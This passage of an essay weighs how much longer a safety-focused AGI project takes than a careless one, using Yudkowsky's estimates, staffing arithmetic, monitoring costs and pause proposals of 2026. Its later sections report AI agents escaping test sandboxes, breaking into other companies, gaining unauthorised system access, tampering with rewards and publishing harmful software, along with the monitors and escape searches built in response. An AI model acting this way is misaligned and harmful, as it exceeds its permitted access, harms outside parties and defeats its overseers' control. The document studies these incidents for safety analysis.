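- a responsible project, which hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of building an aligned advanced AI;
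- a careless project, which cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence.

Both know the same things about how to build an AGI and have similar computing power. Yudkowsky claimed that the responsible project would normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project takes t years, the minimum delay in years is

min(t/2, 2).

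The two limits are equal when t is 4.

| Careless project | Minimum delay | Responsible project takes at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 18 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | 12 years |

If AI shortened a four-year project to six months, the minimum delay would fall from two years to three months. The actual delay would fall that far only if the safety steps sped up as much as everything else. If a final test still took a year, the responsible project would last 18 months, three times as long as the careless one. Yudkowsky's claim would still be true, but the three-month minimum would be much shorter than the lead the project needed.

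The 25% standard also makes the claim modest. A project that only just meets it fails almost three times out of four, and a 95% chance of success would presumably take longer. Since the claim sets no upper limit, it is compatible with Soares's 25-year chains.

### Space probes, surgeons and optimistic schedules

Yudkowsky wrote the page for people who agreed that an AI can be very intelligent without having good goals, but who expected good goals to add little development time. He replied that engineers usually need at least 50% more time when a product has to be safe, work the first time in conditions nobody can test beforehand, or avoid even one catastrophic failure. His comparisons included:

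- a space probe, which needs exceptional checking because nobody can correct it after launch;
- some NASA software, which engineers made almost free of bugs at 100 times the usual cost per line of code;
- OpenBSD, a secure operating system whose developers kept the code smaller than that of larger Linux projects and, he guessed, spent far more than 50% extra time approving each part;
- surgery on people, which he thought takes at least 50% longer than equally complex surgery on large plants would if killing 10% of them were acceptable.

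He measured none of these delays. The comparisons make it plausible that safety takes extra time, but they are too rough to distinguish a 50% delay from one of 20% or 200%.

He also argued that engineers who don't know which part of a system will fail have to strengthen all of it. His example was the Space Shuttle, since a failed rubber seal destroyed Challenger in 1986. The example fits imperfectly, because some engineers had warned about the seals the night before the launch and managers went ahead anyway. Waiting a few days for warmer weather might have helped more than reinforcing every part.

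For an AGI project, Yudkowsky listed more specific delays. People might have to approve every major event before the AI could continue. The AI could improve only small parts of itself, so programmers would have to do some work by hand that a careless project would leave to the AI. They would build tools to monitor it, and perhaps a separate AI to inspect it. When something surprising happened, they would stop and find the cause instead of trying patches until the system seemed to work again.

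He also thought a careful team could not use an enormous neural network in any part of the system that people had to understand fully. This rule is much more restrictive now than it was in 2017, because developers now build the most capable systems almost entirely from such networks. A project that applied it strictly could not use the leading method, and might take many times as long as its competitors or never finish.

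Another reason was that people are too optimistic about schedules. Yudkowsky recalled an experiment in which students estimated how long their work would take. Their average-case estimates were indistinguishable from their best-case estimates, and the work usually took slightly longer than even their worst-case estimates. He suspected that people who expected alignment to add little time were also describing the best case.

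This bias affects careless projects too. Suppose a careless project plans to take 12 months and a responsible one plans to take 15. If both take 50% longer than planned, they finish in 18 months and 22.5 months, and the responsible project still takes 25% longer than the careless one. The bias raises that percentage only if safety work overruns proportionally more than other work. If the three extra months of safety work take six and everything else runs on time, the responsible project takes 50% longer.

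Yudkowsky expected safety work to contain more surprises because it is new and has to succeed in untested conditions. He thought any experienced software manager would doubt that a project to build a safe, partly superhuman AI could take only 1.5 times as long as one that cut every corner.

### When more work means more time

Most of these examples show that safety takes more work. Whether it also takes more calendar time depends on how well people can divide the work. Yudkowsky's comparison holds the two projects' ideas and computing power fixed but not their staff, so the responsible project could hire more people.

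Suppose ten programmers could write a program in a year at ordinary standards. If each line took 100 times as much work, the program would take 1,000 programmer-years. The same ten people would need a century, but a thousand people who divided the work perfectly would need only a year. Research on staffing suggests a result in between. If the exponent λ in Jones's equation is 0.85, a hundred times as many people work about 50 times as fast and finish in two years. If λ is 0.5, they finish in ten. A hundredfold increase in work can therefore cause a large delay, but much less than a hundredfold one.

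A careful team can also save time by building less. If OpenBSD's developers spent twice as long on each function but wrote half as many, they would take no longer than a less careful team.

Yudkowsky's costs fall into three groups:

| Kind of cost | Examples | Would more people shorten the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour that people can share | Monitoring tools, an AI that inspects the main one, many small checks | Yes, for most of it |
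| Gates that the project must pass in order | Human approval of major events, long tests of the whole system, finding the cause of a surprise | Only a little |
| Shortcuts that the project gives up | Letting the AI redesign itself freely, enormous neural networks in parts people must understand | Only if people can do the same job another way |

In a made-up example, a careless project takes 100 people 12 months. Safety adds 40 researcher-years of labour, 20 approvals that stop all other work for three days each, and a month lost because the team gives up a shortcut. If the same 100 people do everything, the extra labour takes 4.8 months and the approvals take two. With the lost month, the total delay is 7.8 months, or 65%.

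If another 100 people do the extra labour while the main work continues, only the approvals and the lost month still add time, and the delay falls to three months, or 25%. The project would need about 50 approvals of this length to reach Yudkowsky's 50% again. So his estimate is much more secure for a project that can't hire than for one with plenty of money, unless the approvals are numerous or slow.

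Extra staff can also shorten the time an AI spends waiting for permission. Suppose it needs permission for 1,000 major actions, one after another, and each decision takes an hour. A single team working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks. Teams working in shifts around the clock would need about six. Hiring still more people would save time only if it made each decision faster.

### Which costs AI can reduce

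AI assistance should help most with the labour, since AI systems can write monitoring software and run many tests at once. It helps less with an approval step that exists because people want to make the decision themselves.

Anthropic met this problem in 2026 with its reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by earning rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system that reviewed every environment before and during training. The system made searching for faults quick, but a person still had to decide whether each flagged problem was real. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and faults were accumulating faster than people could deal with them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

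A project can avoid part of the queue by letting work continue until a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. This delays far less work than asking permission for every major action, but an AI could do a lot of damage in an hour.

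OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If a project already used all its chips for that activity and could not buy more, adding the monitoring would make the same work take about 20% longer. Extra chips would remove the delay, but in Yudkowsky's comparison the responsible project can't have many more chips than its competitor.

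Some safety work can overlap with capabilities research or even help it. In April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for faults such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating. A model that passes a programming task by cheating doesn't learn much programming from it. A developer who didn't care about safety but wanted a capable model would therefore have reason to fix many of the same faults, so that work should not count toward the delay.

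### A year or two, many years or decades

The time people now ask for ranges from weeks to decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used it to advance alignment. If models would otherwise reach those levels in a year, developers would have to halve the pace of progress to gain one year, or cut it to a third to gain two.

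Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what developers would do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He therefore agrees with those critics of Soares who think much alignment research had to wait for capable models, but he wants developers to spend longer at the current level of capability.

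An Anthropic co-founder would use the extra time to run AI development more reliably, work on alignment, study what happens inside models and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Many people can share much of this work. A year or two could be enough if these tasks cover most of what remains, but not if the field also has to replace its basic concepts.

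Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November is more specific about time. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei proposed that the law require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

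Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days absurdly short. He assumed that Claude would reach the level of ability that worries him within six more generations, and called this assumption optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of Amodei's year or two. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because developers could continue capabilities research with older models.

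A waiting period could still be useful to safety researchers, who may use the new model from the first day. If the model worked at Finnveden's figure of 15 times human speed, a 14-day wait would give them about seven months of serial research.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). It doesn't request a particular amount of time. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as being able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. Building those tools also takes time, and if developers wait for an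 emergency to begin, they may have no way to check that their competitors have stopped too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new AI abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked companies to agree on a common pace and keep cooperating until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities, however long that took.

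Lifland thinks a year or two is far too short. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

MIRI asks for the longest delay, with a draft treaty that could last for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that a long halt would leave time to increase human intelligence, so that more capable people could work on alignment. This might shorten the research, but increasing intelligence would itself require a long series of steps. If the only workable method had to begin before birth, researchers would first have to develop it and show that it was safe, and the first people to benefit would then need about 25 years to grow up and learn the subject.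 Methods that worked on adults could be much quicker.

These requests differ partly because people disagree about what makes alignment hard. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi attributes to Amodei the view that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will be enough for superintelligence.

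Even people who expect more time to help disagree about how much is needed. One critic of Anthropic put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% if the company led the field by three months, and thought that two or three years spent well on safety would lower that chance substantially.

### Chips that accumulate during a halt

The main objection to halting AI development is that computing power may keep growing during the halt. Developers could then make a sudden jump when the halt ended, giving society less chance to adapt than gradual progress would.

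Chips made during a halt would also cancel part of the delay. At the growth rates Lermen uses, chips would multiply computing power by about 11 over two years, and better methods would multiply its effect by 8. If a two-year halt stopped progress on methods but not the production of chips, developers could use the 11-fold increase as soon as the halt ended. Making up for the missing improvements in methods would then take about 11 months at the old pace, so the halt would delay a given level of effective computing power by about 11 months. A halt that also stopped chip production would delay it by the full two years.

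If Anyone Builds It replies that racing ahead would not make progress gradual. Human intelligence grew slowly by human standards but too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might quickly discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which the same resources could run a thousand faster systems. There is much room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

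The page adds that training an AI may take far more computing power than running it. In that case, developers would have enough chips to run large numbers of copies as soon as training finished, with or without a halt. It also points out that Altman defended rapid progress in 2023 with the argument about accumulated chips, then hurried to build far more computing capacity himself.

This is a good reply to people who want to race, but chips that accumulate during a halt would still make its end more dangerous. A long halt therefore needs either limits on chips or confidence that nobody will end it before alignment is ready.

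### What companies did with the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies paused some of their work, though Anthropic had begun to slow parts of its training earlier in the year.

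| Company and time | What stopped | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Part of one RL training run, which went back to an earlier point | 3 days of training lost | Changing environments that had taught the model to game its rewards |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Rebuilding the training software and checking the environments |
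| Anthropic, summer | Training in higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Building a monitor for escape attempts |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | Isolating systems and monitoring more of them |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Longer than the 2-week pause | Smaller training runs and tests of the safeguards |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Searching for escape routes and closing them |
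| Anthropic, November to January | Start of initial training for the next model | At least 6 weeks | Improving security and alignment |

Most of this work was engineering. OpenAI described its summer changes as "substantial engineering work". Anthropic told Axios that its pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Yudkowsky listed these kinds of delay in 2017, including new monitoring tools and stopping after a surprise.

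The companies could divide much of the work among many people or machines. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown faults in widely used software and in OpenAI's own services, and that the company resumed training after repairs.

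These delays were much smaller than Yudkowsky's 50%. OpenAI's two pauses in RL training lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all its work, the work of the first nine months of 2026 would have taken only about 10% longer. The actual slowdown was probably smaller, since OpenAI says that its summer pause "did not halt all research". Anthropic's six weeks would add about 12% to a one-year project.

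But neither company is clearly running Yudkowsky's responsible project, and nobody knows whether their methods would give an AGI a 25% chance of being aligned. The figures also leave out safety work that the companies did without stopping. They show how quickly large AI companies could fix particular faults, which is a much smaller task than aligning an AGI.

OpenAI resumed training after its summer pause with stronger isolation and monitoring, but in September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The next search found weaknesses that the earlier work had missed. A company that learns about its remaining faults this way needs several rounds of repair, and a large staff shortens each round but doesn't guarantee that it is the last.

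Outside checks also took longer than the pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

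Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's latest delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal technology blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, citing only better protection against theft of the model. Amodei's essay also mentioned alignment. If the investor document is more exact than the essay, most of the six weeks went to security engineering.

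The companies did some research over the same months. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat, to see whether this would make it misbehave elsewhere. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly, as did the same model before this training. The experiment gave developers a specific reason to fix environments that allow cheating, though Anthropic doesn't think these environments are the only cause of misalignment.

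OpenAI based a new test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while a newer model, Astra, never did. OpenAI built the test in a few weeks, but it attributes Astra's better behaviour to several alignment projects that had been running for much longer.

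Finding out why a model misbehaved was also slow. Anthropic's later assessment of its own incidents examined the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, which had published harmful software on the real internet while claiming to be in a simulation. Anthropic used Claude to help search roughly 481 million records for similar cases, and reran parts of the incident with changed evidence. It found that the model had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real, but could not identify a single root cause in its training. Anthropic also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate independently, with the option of more. Yudkowsky's responsible project would have stopped until it understood the surprise, but Anthropic had newer models in use before it published the assessment.
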